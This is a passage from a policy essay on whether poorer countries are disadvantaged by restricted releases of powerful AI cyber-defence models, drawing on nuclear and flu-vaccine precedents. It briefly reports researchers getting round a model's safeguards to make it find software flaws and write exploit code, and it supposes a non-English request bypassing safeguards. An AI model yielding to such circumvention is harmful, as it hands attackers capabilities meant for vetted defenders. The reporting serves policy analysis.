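| 26 June | The department exempted "trusted partners" for Mythos 5 | A set of American organisations for Mythos 5, nobody for Fable 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifted the order | The public for Fable 5 from 1 July, with foreign partners still waiting for Mythos 5 on 30 June |
| 6 October | Anthropic opened three tiers of access to its cyber models | Organisations and individuals who pass its checks |

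Anthropic did not say which countries the June newcomers came from. The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*, citing one unnamed source, lists 14: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Adding the United States and Britain would make 16, so the list may be complete.

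India is the only poorer country on the list of those with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported that a small number of Indian organisations would get the model, without naming them. According to Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India*, Bloomberg expected them to include Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, two large software companies, and CERT-In, the national agency for cyber emergencies. The list has no country in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia, not even Kenya, which belongs to the international network of testing institutes.

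The list leaves out Singapore, so wealth alone doesn't explain it. Anthropic says it looked for organisations where a successful attack would be catastrophic, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Indian software companies meet that standard easily because they maintain systems for clients around the world. Malawi's power company could never meet it, because even a nationwide blackout, though a disaster for everyone who lives there, would affect only about 20 million people.

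The standard is defensible if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with 200 places, but Anthropic probably had other considerations too. In April, the company wrote that the new cyber capabilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to "maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Diplomacy may also have helped. Business Today reports that the Indian government and Indian companies had been talking to American officials about testing Mythos. A smaller country would have found such talks harder to arrange.

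### The rules since October

The written rules now allow much wider access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the three tiers that replaced the original scheme. Individuals can apply for the lowest tier, Defense Access, which covers tasks such as analysing malicious software and confirming flaws. A security researcher in Lagos would need a paid account, a passport or other official photo identification, and possibly a selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The rules set no nationality requirement, though Anthropic doesn't offer its products in every country.

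The higher tiers are only for organisations. Red Team Access allows authorised teams to simulate attacks, and a company that wants to test its own systems has to document its security programme. It can do this with a recognised security certificate, the cybersecurity section of its annual report, or a bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. It also needs background checks, staff with professional certificates or other proof of skill, and login methods that resist phishing. These conditions are reasonable for a tool that can break into computers, but an organisation that meets all of them already has fairly good security, so they exclude many of the organisations that need help most.

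Specialized Access is for using the most dangerous techniques to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews every application with the American government and has set no deadline for its reviews. Anthropic says most operators don't need this tier. But if Ghana's central bank did, American officials would help decide whether it could use the model to run test attacks on its own payment system.

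OpenAI also divides access into tiers. By June, it had given GPT-5.5, which the Financial Times describes as similar in ability to Mythos, to a larger group of trusted partners. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, OpenAI's Daybreak programme had two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue offered general models adapted to defensive work, and Daybreak Red offered models trained to find flaws and confirm that attackers could exploit them. Partners such as Accenture, Cisco and Cloudflare use the models to protect their customers, so a bank in Accra that buys Cloudflare's services may benefit without applying for access itself.

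OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, a month after pausing it over safety concerns (Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). It first gave access to a limited set of organisations and promised access to paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers was to get the model's full cyber capabilities. In November, OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for research on software flaws (Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). Neither company's rules show how many approved users work in poorer countries, and without that number we can't tell whether the formal openness has made much difference there.

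### The case for restriction

The ability to find software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview publicly on 7 April, Malawi's government could have used it immediately, but so could any criminal gang. The gangs would have had a large advantage, because a defender has to find a flaw, write a fix and install it on every affected machine, whereas an attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

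Countries with weak defences would probably have suffered most. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reported that only about half the countries in an International Monetary Fund survey had a cybersecurity strategy for their financial sector or dedicated cybersecurity regulations. The Fund found that policy was often insufficient, especially in developing economies. According to the Senegalese site Seneweb, the Fund's head, Kristalina Georgieva, warned in April 2026 that the international community could not collectively protect the monetary system against large cyber risks.

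An immediate public release would therefore have treated countries equally, but poorer countries had good reason to fear it. Critics have a stronger case against how Anthropic chose which organisations would get the model first.

Tuhu Nugraha, an Indonesian digital business specialist, argues in Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* that restricted release gives some countries early warning and time to prepare, while others have to react once the capability has spread. He wants poorer countries to share warnings, test how their banks and power companies would cope with new attacks, and bargain as a group for intelligence and limited testing partnerships. He doesn't ask Anthropic to publish the model.

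Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) also raises the concern that if only American companies can find the most dangerous flaws, most of the world's governments and central banks will rely on them for security. Its account of who had access is slightly out of date, because Anthropic expanded the scheme the day before it was published. But the new participants still rely on an American company, which can withdraw their access.

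### Do the repairs reach everyone?

The best reply to Nugraha is that countries didn't need access to Mythos to benefit from it. Linux runs most of the world's servers, in poor countries as well as rich ones. Anthropic used Mythos to find several Linux flaws that together could give an attacker complete control of a machine, and Linux's maintainers fixed them for everyone. According to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026), Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it estimated were serious. Independent reviewers had checked 1,752 of those rated serious and confirmed that over 90% were real.

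This substantially protects people who paid nothing and didn't apply. It is also a reason to choose partners by how widely their software is used, since giving a place to the Linux Foundation probably does more for Malawi than giving one to a Malawian ministry.

However, flaws still have to be fixed after they are found. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and fixing what the model finds. Users then have to install the fix. In 2017, a self-spreading program infected over 200,000 computers worldwide and disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had published an update about two months earlier that would have stopped it, but many organisations hadn't installed it. If hospitals in a rich country can leave a serious flaw open for two months, a clinic with no technical staff and an expensive internet connection may leave it open for years. Unlicensed copies of commercial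 software, which may not receive updates at all, are also more common in poorer countries.

Updates can even increase the risk to people who don't install them. Attackers can compare the old version of a program with the new one to work out where the flaw was, and AI models also make this comparison faster. A flaw that nobody knew about for 27 years becomes public knowledge on the day its repair is published, and anyone who hasn't installed the update then faces attackers who know what to look for.

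Other weaknesses lie outside shared software. A tax office may run a program that a local firm wrote for it in 2009, which no foreign partner has any reason to scan. Attackers can also exploit careless habits and stolen passwords. The Financial Times reported that Swift, the international payments network, was among the organisations that got Mythos in June. Banks in poorer countries use Swift too, but fixing every flaw in its central systems would probably not have prevented the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. The thieves broke into the bank's own computers and sent payment orders that looked genuine.

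Access to Mythos would have helped the tax office find flaws in its program, but the office would still have needed programmers to fix them. Most poorer countries would probably have gained more in April from money and staff to install updates than from a licence to use the model. This weakens the complaint that they were last to receive the model, and whether they received other help matters more.

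In September, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* offered American federal, state, local and tribal governments free licences, half-price usage and support for their cyber defenders. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that Anthropic committed up to $15 million to help state, local, tribal and territorial governments protect themselves. Both companies evidently accept that public bodies with small budgets need more than the right to apply. A ministry in Lusaka has an even smaller budget and isn't eligible for either offer. An American company may reasonably help American towns first, particularly when it wants them as customers, but it can't then claim to direct its help to those with the weakest defences.

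Some spending does reach poorer countries indirectly. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for developers of open-source software, according to the Thai government's cyber agency (ThaiCERT, *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, 2026). How much this helps poorer countries depends on which projects get the credits. For example, health ministries in dozens of these countries use DHIS2, a free program for tracking disease and vaccinations. If Anthropic chose projects by how much poorer countries rely on them, DHIS2 would rank near the top, and those countries could benefit without access to a dangerous model.

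### Does it matter if exclusion is short?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best restricted ones by months. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. If that is right, Malawi's government will get a comparable model by mid-2027 whether or not Anthropic approves its application.

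The later release of a comparable open model limits the harm of exclusion, but less than it seems to. Criminals can download the open model too, so an excluded country gets the tool at about the same time as its attackers. It misses the months of restriction, which are the only time when defenders have the tool and most attackers don't.

Still, poorer countries were never completely excluded. In June, Anthropic had already released Claude Security, which scans code for flaws using less capable public models. It isn't a full substitute for the restricted models, but a tax office that has never scanned its program would probably find plenty to fix with it. The longest formal exclusion from Anthropic's most capable cyber models lasted about six months, from April to October.

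A longer restriction would help slow defenders only if they used the extra time. If it ended after companies such as Microsoft had fixed their products but before hospitals had installed the updates, it would mainly protect the companies. Anyone who decides when to lift a restriction should therefore look at how many machines have been updated, including in countries where updating is slow.

### The order of 12 June

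Anthropic's restricted release separated organisations by importance and security, whereas the American government's order used nationality. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify some software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Officials feared that people could use Fable to reach abilities that Anthropic had reserved for approved users of Mythos 5. Some reports said officials were worried about a group linked to China, though The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* notes that the claim rests on anonymous sources.

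If the fear had been justified, shutting the model off would have protected people everywhere, especially those with the weakest defences. The known evidence suggests the fear was exaggerated. Anthropic had objected from the start that other models could find the same flaws, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that every model the company tried could also write the same code. One of these was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer that usually lets anyone download its models. An American order can't keep a model like that from foreigners. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outsiders can check it because most of the models it compared are public.

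Nationality was also a poor guide to danger. The order barred British banks and nurses in Kenya, but not American criminals. It covered every foreign person in the world, even though the department relied partly on a rule meant to keep technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls that scope unprecedented on those grounds. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order overturned.

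Critics of digital colonialism can point to the White House order as proof of how much control one government has. But SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the order also covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It separated the United States from everyone else, and a similar restriction in September shut out Britain's testing institute. An alliance with Washington evidently offers less protection than critics of a rich countries' club might assume.

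At first, the order hardly treated foreigners worse than Americans, because Anthropic couldn't check nationality quickly enough and nobody had either model between 12 and 26 June. The department then allowed a set of American organisations and their employees, including foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. The Sri Lankan outlet Hiru News reported that other companies still needed a licence. In the same report, a lawyer for an American free speech group complained that nobody knew how officials had picked the approved companies. For a few days, the most capable cyber model was available to American defenders but not to foreign partners.

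In *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor* (2026), the development writer Wayan Vota says that African ministries, start-ups and clinics were beginning to build on Fable when a foreign government switched it off. He argues that access somebody else can revoke is "a subscription with a kill switch". He adds that Africa can't simply run such models itself, because it has about 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data centre capacity.

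Vota probably overstates the immediate harm. Fable had been available for only three days, too short a time for many clinics to come to depend on it, and Anthropic said its other models would keep working. But the precedent is worrying, because a hospital that has used a model for three years could lose it just as suddenly, and its staff may have forgotten how to do the work without it. Officials could reduce this danger without giving up emergency powers, for example by exempting hospitals and other essential services, or by letting them keep an older model while the government investigates the new one.

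After the order ended, it was still unclear when the government might issue another one. According to The Next Web, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the American government. None of these promises gives foreign customers notice or an appeal. Chatham House recommends that countries outside the United States and China bargain together, since AI companies want them as customers. Bargaining might get them notice from a company, but a company can't promise to disobey its own government.

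### Would slowing down keep latecomers behind?

Restricted release delays the spread of existing capabilities, while some people in the industry want to slow the development of new ones. Employees called for this in a letter in July 2026, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

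The development objection is that those leading in AI want to stop the race while they are ahead. Countries that grew rich by burning coal later asked others to burn less of it, and a slowdown in AI could look similar. American companies would keep their powerful models, customers and fortunes, while an Indian company would be prevented from building an equal model.

Supporters of a slowdown can reply that it restricts only the leading developers. No company in Malawi is close enough to the frontier to be slowed. A slowdown also helps latecomers catch up, at least if they don't depend on learning from the leaders' newest models. Indian developers who are 12 months behind, for example, can halve the gap if the leaders pause for six.

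Whether a ban on training models above a certain capability shuts out poorer countries depends on its terms. If the limit is at the level the leaders have reached, latecomers can still catch up. If it is lower, and the leaders may keep what they have already built, the ban makes their advantage permanent, much as nuclear rules let five states keep weapons that others had to renounce. Latecomers should therefore be less concerned about the limit itself than about exemptions for existing models.

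They also have reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's wish for a decisive American and allied lead is hard to reconcile with a slowdown that lets others catch up. A country that slows its own companies and wants to stay ahead must also slow its rivals, perhaps by denying them chips. China is the most likely target, since its developers are closest to catching up with the Americans. But such measures could also affect India or Brazil, and it would then be false to reply that a slowdown binds only the leaders.

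Another version of the objection is that a slowdown could delay benefits to poorer countries, such as a cure or a better teaching tool. Most of these countries will use frontier models rather than build them. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, almost all of them in Africa. If slower AI progress delayed the end of malaria by a year, about 600,000 more people would die.

That is a terrible loss, but it has to be compared with the danger. With more than 8 billion people in the world, a delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000 would save over 800,000 lives on average. Counting only the roughly 1.5 billion Africans, the delay would have to lower the chance by about one in 2,500 to offset the loss. The objection is stronger from an African point of view, as one would expect if Africans bear most of the disease and everyone shares the danger. But even one in 2,500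 is a small reduction if the danger is as serious as supporters of a slowdown believe.

The calculation doesn't show that a slowdown would achieve any such reduction, and it might achieve none if reckless developers overtook the careful ones. On the other side, the assumption that AI would end malaria a year earlier is very generous. Bed nets and effective drugs already exist, and people still die because these don't reach them. Many clinics also lack reliable electricity. During a slowdown, clinics could still use every model already released, and most have barely begun to do so.

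A slowdown would still do some harm to poorer countries. Small, cheap models tend to improve as developers learn from large ones, so a model that writes Hausa badly today might take longer to get better. This is a reason to exempt work on languages and efficiency, which seems feasible because neither requires more dangerous capabilities.

A slowdown would also give defenders who are slow to install updates more time to do so before the next jump in attackers' abilities. A health ministry that has to send technicians to hundreds of rural clinics could gain a lot from an extra six months, while a company that updates its computers every week gains little. If somebody pays for the technicians, poorer countries have a stronger interest in a slowdown than rich ones on this point.

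Few people in poorer countries seem to have responded publicly to either call. The Congolese foreign minister spoke at the Security Council in the same month as Amodei's essay, but his speech was about who shapes standards, not how fast companies should build. Nugraha, writing about Mythos before either call, assumed that frontier development would continue and asked how poorer countries could prepare. The governments that prioritized capacity-building ahead of the Geneva meeting might oppose anything that delays it, or might welcome the time to build up their own expertise. The evidence is too thin to show whether they regard a slowdown as protection or as another rule made without them.

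## What did poorer countries win from earlier regimes against catastrophe?

Powerful countries have twice before asked poorer ones to accept limits or hand something over for everyone's safety, once over nuclear weapons and once over pandemic flu. Both times, poorer countries called the arrangement unequal and asked for benefit sharing, which gives countries that supply inputs or accept restrictions a share of the resulting protection or technology. They got firmer terms over flu than over nuclear weapons, and the reason helps show what they could win over AI.

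### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in 1968. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other country that joins gives up the bomb. The United Nations' disarmament office publishes the full text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The main promises are these:

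- **Articles I and II.** The five won't give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them. The other parties won't make or receive them.
- **Article III.** The other parties accept inspections of all their nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The five have no such duty.
- **Article IV.** Every party has an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Those able to help others develop it must do so, with consideration for the needs of developing areas.
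- **Article V.** The other parties can have the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions cheaply. In the 1960s, some engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with them.
- **Article VI.** All parties will negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race and to disarm.

Some of these promises are much more precise than others. A founding member without nuclear weapons had to start negotiating its inspection agreement within 180 days of the treaty taking effect and bring it into force within another 18 months. Article VI sets no date for disarmament and provides for no inspectors.

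The most valuable thing poorer countries gained from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was probably each other's restraint. Malawi is safer because none of its neighbours has nuclear weapons. UNODA's overview lists 191 states that have joined the treaty, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

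The record on peaceful technology is mixed. The atomic energy agency helps poorer countries use radiation to treat cancer and control insect pests, but few of them have nuclear power, probably more because of the cost of reactors than because of any broken promise. Africa's only working nuclear power station, at Koeberg in South Africa, opened in 1984, seven years before South Africa joined the treaty. No country received a peaceful nuclear explosion, and there is now little demand for them.

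Poorer countries gained least on disarmament. The world's arsenals shrank from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mostly through agreements between Washington and Moscow, but none of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty has given up its weapons.

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty once gave poorer countries some leverage over the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. It let a majority of all parties decide after 25 years whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for fixed periods, and poorer countries had that majority in 1995. Fixed periods would have forced the five to return regularly to ask for another extension. Instead, the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, in return for promises that included a ban on nuclear tests and work towards a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The test ban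 has still not entered into force, and the zone does not exist. Any party can still threaten to leave on three months' notice, but for most poorer countries this would be an empty threat, since they couldn't build a bomb anyway. They can't easily amend the treaty either, because Article VIII gives each of the five a veto.

### India's charge of "nuclear apartheid"

India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998). He asked why nuclear weapons would be dangerous in Indian hands if they made the five recognized nuclear powers safer. He argued that the 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made an unequal arrangement permanent, and that the test ban came only after those five powers had carried out more than 2,000 tests.

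Singh's phrase "a sort of international nuclear apartheid" referred to who was protected by nuclear weapons as well as who possessed them. By his account, North America, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Australasia were all protected by nuclear weapons, either their own or an ally's. China had its own, and only Africa and southern Asia were left out. India had fought a war with China in 1962, two years before China's first nuclear test. Singh also accused China of helping Pakistan to build a bomb, in violation of the treaty and without any penalty.

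He was right that the treaty is unequal, since it divides countries by what they had done before a particular date. He could also cite the International Court of Justice, which held unanimously in 1996 that states must pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament. But an unequal rule can still leave the countries it disadvantages safer than no rule would. An article in Himal, a South Asian magazine, rejected fighting nuclear apartheid with an "anti-imperialist" bomb. It argued that India had been more secure just before the tests than a decade earlier, and that the government had abandoned its own view that nuclear deterrence was "abhorrent". Pakistan tested its own weapons two weeks after India did, which left India with an openly nuclear-armed rival on its border.

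India later did better outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty than most poorer countries did as members. In 2008, the main nuclear exporters agreed to sell it fuel and reactors, although it had kept its bombs and never signed the treaty. India had a large market for reactors and was useful to the United States as a counterweight to China. It had also gone without most nuclear trade for more than three decades, which few poorer countries could endure for the sake of a principle.

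### The viruses Indonesia kept

Flu viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need recent samples. Since 1952, national laboratories had sent samples for free to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), which studied them and passed suitable strains to manufacturers. In the 2000s, the network was most worried about H5N1, a bird flu that killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. By early 2007, it had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country.

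Indonesia stopped sharing its samples after learning that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from one of them. In a pandemic, rich countries' advance orders would have taken most of the limited supply, and Indonesians could have died of a virus that their own samples had helped others defend against. Critics replied that Indonesia was endangering everyone, including Indonesians, because without the samples, scientists abroad couldn't check whether the virus had begun to spread easily between people.

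The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, called for new sharing rules in May 2007. The negotiations took four years. While they were under way, a different flu caused a pandemic in 2009, and rich countries bought most of the vaccine.

The result was the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011. A vaccine maker that wants samples from the network has to sign a contract with WHO and choose at least two commitments from a list. For example, it can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, reserve at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price, or license its technology to manufacturers in poorer countries. WHO may negotiate percentages between 5% and 20%. Companies that use the network also pay about half its running costs, and their share was initially $28 million a year.

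The companies have paid that money, but the vaccine promise is untested because no flu pandemic has occurred since 2011. The Framework doesn't cover other diseases, so it didn't help poorer countries when rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines.

### The unfinished annex

The World Health Assembly adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, which WHO describes as legally binding. During a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers are to make 20% of their production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO in real time. They are to donate at least half of that share and offer the rest at affordable prices. The 20% share is double the usual figure in the flu contracts, but still modest given that more than 80% of the world's people live in low- and middle-income countries.

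Countries can't sign the agreement until they finish an annex on access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits. In May 2026, they asked for up to another year to negotiate it, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* says the main dispute is over rich countries' demand that companies and researchers have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Poorer countries would then have to share their data without knowing who had used it, so they couldn't hold anyone to a promise of vaccines. Under the terms discussed in July, users wouldn't have to sign enforceable contracts either.

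In September, negotiators were still discussing which pathogens, laboratories and databases the system should cover, as Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* for the advocacy group Third World Network. After another round in November, they recommitted to finishing in time for the Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

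### Why Indonesia could bargain

Indonesia won concessions because other countries needed its H5N1 samples for their own safety and couldn't get them elsewhere. The virus also infected people in Vietnam and Egypt, but the strains in Indonesia were different, and a vaccine matched to another strain might have worked badly against them. The Indonesian government controlled the laboratories that held the samples, so one minister could stop the supply.

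Most poorer countries had nothing comparable to withhold in the nuclear case. The five nuclear-weapon states most wanted signatures from countries that could soon have built a bomb, and many of those countries, such as West Germany, Japan and Sweden, were rich.

This lesson rests on very few cases, and the unfair distribution of vaccine in 2009 probably helped the flu negotiators too. But the current dispute over sequences fits the same explanation. In January 2020, companies began designing COVID-19 vaccines within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome, without waiting for a physical sample. Once a sequence is online, its owner can no longer withhold it until the terms are right, as it could with a sample.

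### What could poorer countries withhold from AI developers?

An input gives poorer countries this kind of leverage if it is hard to replace, they can withhold it together, and others need it for their own safety.

| Input | Hard to replace? | Could poorer countries withhold it together? | Do others need it for their own safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian flu samples, 2007 | Yes | Yes, Indonesia could do so alone | Yes |
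| Routine data work | No | Hardly | Slightly |
| Text already on the web | No | No | Slightly |
| Reports of local misuse and failures | Often | Partly | Yes |
| Minerals | Some of them | Sometimes | No, but they need them to build AI |
| Markets | Only large ones | Only if they pool them | Indirectly |
| Votes in the UN | Only for a universal treaty | Yes | Only if safety depends on such a treaty |

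Routine data work gives poorer countries little leverage because developers can send it elsewhere. OpenAI released ChatGPT nine months after Sama cancelled its Kenyan contracts with the company, so losing that supplier evidently didn't prevent the release. People who can recognise a dangerous answer in Hausa or Somali are harder to replace, but a developer that couldn't hire them might release its model without testing it in those languages.

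Most data gives poorer countries no more bargaining power, since developers have already copied the public web. The closest match to a virus sample may be a report of how a model failed or how criminals misused it. If a bank in Lagos discovers that a request in Yoruba gets round a model's safeguards, people everywhere need to know, because anyone could use the same trick. Developers can often find such abuse in their own records, but not when somebody runs a downloaded model privately. Still, governments would find it hard to bargain with these reports, because victims and journalists can publish them, and a government that kept one secret would leave its own banks exposed while it negotiated.

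Minerals are the source of leverage that people mention most often. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* predicts that countries will use scarce minerals or cheap energy to deter others from cutting them off from frontier AI. China used minerals as leverage in April 2025, when it restricted exports of seven rare earth elements in response to American tariffs, according to *AI Governance and the Geopolitics of Extraction*. But China's leverage comes largely from refining, and a country that only mines ore controls much less of the supply. ORF America's *Securing Critical Minerals at Scale* reports that the top three refining nations' share of key energy minerals rose from about 82% in 2020 to 86% in 2024.

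A poorer country can still affect a mineral market if it produces enough. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and the price rose after it suspended exports in 2025. However, cobalt goes mainly into batteries, not AI chips. World Trade Organization rules allow exporters to impose many such restrictions, but the British Academy's *Fragmentation Securitisation and Interdependencies in the Global Economy* describes how the United States has responded by forming a club of aligned countries called FORGE. The United States also invited representatives of 54 countries to a minerals meeting in Washington in February 2026, though Eco-Business' *What does the US pursuit of critical minerals mean* considers the likely gains for producers uncertain. Each producer has an incentive to accept a separate deal, and each deal weakens the other producers' threat to withhold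 supplies.

Australia is a rich American ally with large mines, but the United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* concludes that its minerals don't yet give it the leverage it needs to secure access to frontier models. Zambia would presumably find this harder still. Rich countries were less safe without Indonesia's flu samples, whereas losing Zambia's copper would make their data centres slower or more expensive to build, which might even make them safer. Zambia could still exchange copper for access to a model, but its finance minister might reasonably prefer to receive a smelter in return.

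### Do consumer countries have bargaining power?

*The Essential Convergence* (2026), launched in Geneva in July by the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group, makes the most detailed case that countries without frontier developers can bargain. It calls rules for developers "supply-side" governance and objects that they depend on the cooperation of a few states. Under "demand-side" governance, importing countries would set their own conditions for any AI system used in their markets, through certification, insurance or government purchasing rules. Developers would have to comply to sell there. Speakers at the launch also mentioned using minerals to bargain for fair deals and keep out dangerous models, according to ICT4Peace, one of the hosts.

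The report proposes that countries use this power to establish a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) lists the compact's five parts: an accord on unacceptable uses, common standards for managing risk, an exchange for incident reports, an insurance facility, and a "two-key" rule under which the most dangerous scientific models need approval from both the developer and an independent body. None of the five is a promise like the one in Article IV or the flu contracts. Poorer countries would help enforce safety standards and benefit from the added safety, but they would have no guaranteed share of the technology.

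The claim about bargaining power is plausible for markets as large as India's but much less so for Malawi's, since developers sometimes withhold products even from rich customers. In 2024, Meta withheld a new model from the European Union because it considered the rules there too unpredictable. The countries the report uses to illustrate bargaining power include the United Arab Emirates and South Korea, which are rich, and Brazil and South Africa, which are among the largest economies on their continents.

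Pooling markets would help. In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union require independent audits and testing before release for access to their combined markets. No developer could easily ignore that group. But most of its purchasing power would be European and Japanese, so poorer members might again find that others had written the conditions.

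Market rules also control where people may sell or use a model, but the worst dangers can come from a model that nobody imported. If criminals in another country use AI to make a pathogen, Brazil's certification scheme won't keep the disease out. *The Essential Convergence* points out that downloadable models escape the control of the country that developed them, but they can escape an importing country's rules just as easily. A ban therefore protects Brazilians from such dangers only if it leads the developer to change the model everywhere or not release it at all.

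Import rules protect people from failures in their own country. A central bank can keep an untested AI agent out of its payment system, whether or not the developer cares about losing the sale. For a small country, this protection may be worth more than any influence over the developer.

### What a vote is worth

Poorer countries have a majority in the UN General Assembly, which appointed the members of its scientific panel on AI even though the United States voted against them. But they can't use that majority to order a company to delay a model, because General Assembly resolutions mostly aren't binding on states, let alone companies.

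Poorer countries' agreement would become much more valuable if the leading AI states wanted a worldwide limit on dangerous models. Such a limit would fail if developers could move to a country that hadn't signed, so a country with cheap electricity and room for data centres could ask for something in return for signing. Like West Germany in 1968, it would have power because its refusal would create a danger. To use that power, it would have to make an ugly threat to host work that others regard as reckless, and its own citizens would share the risk. Countries would have more bargaining power before they signed than afterwards, though a treaty that needed regular renewal would preserve some of it.

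No such treaty is being negotiated, however. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) describes the proposed compact as a set of minimum safeguards, not a central regulator. Such a compact would be easier to agree on but would give holdouts less to bargain with.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

In the nuclear treaty, the governments that made the promises also owned the weapons. Private companies own the leading AI models, so an American president who promised Kenya access would need either their cooperation or a law. The flu framework shows that this problem can be solved, because WHO contracted directly with manufacturers. But the manufacturers agreed because they wanted the virus samples, and poorer countries have yet to find anything that AI developers want as much.

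Inspection is also harder for AI than for nuclear technology. Nuclear inspectors can count fuel rods, and enriching uranium leaves physical traces, but a trained model is a file that someone can copy and run elsewhere. Inspectors could probably watch the large data centres where developers train frontier models, because the centres use enormous amounts of electricity, but they would have much more trouble finding every copy afterwards. Even peaceful nuclear technology proved hard to control. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. A frontier model may be even harder to share safely because, unlike a vaccine, it can help attackers as well as defenders.

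AI capabilities also spread much faster than nuclear weapons. More than 80 years after the first nuclear test, nine countries have the bomb, whereas Anthropic expected other companies to match its restricted Mythos model within 6 to 12 months. The flu negotiations took four years. If poorer countries bargained that long for access to a particular model, it would be obsolete before they got it. They would do better to ask for something that keeps its value, such as a fixed share of the money spent on cyber defence or access to whichever defensive model is currently best.

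## Would the critics' reforms make catastrophe less likely?

Critics of digital colonialism, and researchers who share some of their concerns, have proposed reforms ranging from a new testing institute to letting anyone download powerful models. These could make catastrophe less likely, give the people affected more of a say, or share costs and protection more fairly. Some would do all three, but others would reduce dependence while making dangerous capabilities harder to contain.

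| Reform | Better prevention? | Stronger right to decide? | Fairer costs and protection? | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African testing institute | Yes, if developers give it access | Yes | Yes | A university hub |
| Shared tools and findings | Yes | Slightly | Yes | Free software and some joint tests |
| Labour standards in safety frameworks | Slightly | Slightly | Yes | Little |
| Guaranteed defensive access | Yes, if someone installs the fixes | Only if it is hard to revoke | Yes | Defenders can apply |
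| Shared computing | Slightly | Slightly | Yes | A cluster at the design stage |
| Data sovereignty | Hardly | Yes, if communities hold the rights | Yes | Local projects |
| National frontier models | Probably worse | For governments, less so for citizens | Doubtful, given the cost | Little outside China |
| Open weights at the frontier | Probably worse | For users, not for potential victims | Mixed | Open models trail by months |

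### A testing institute for Africa

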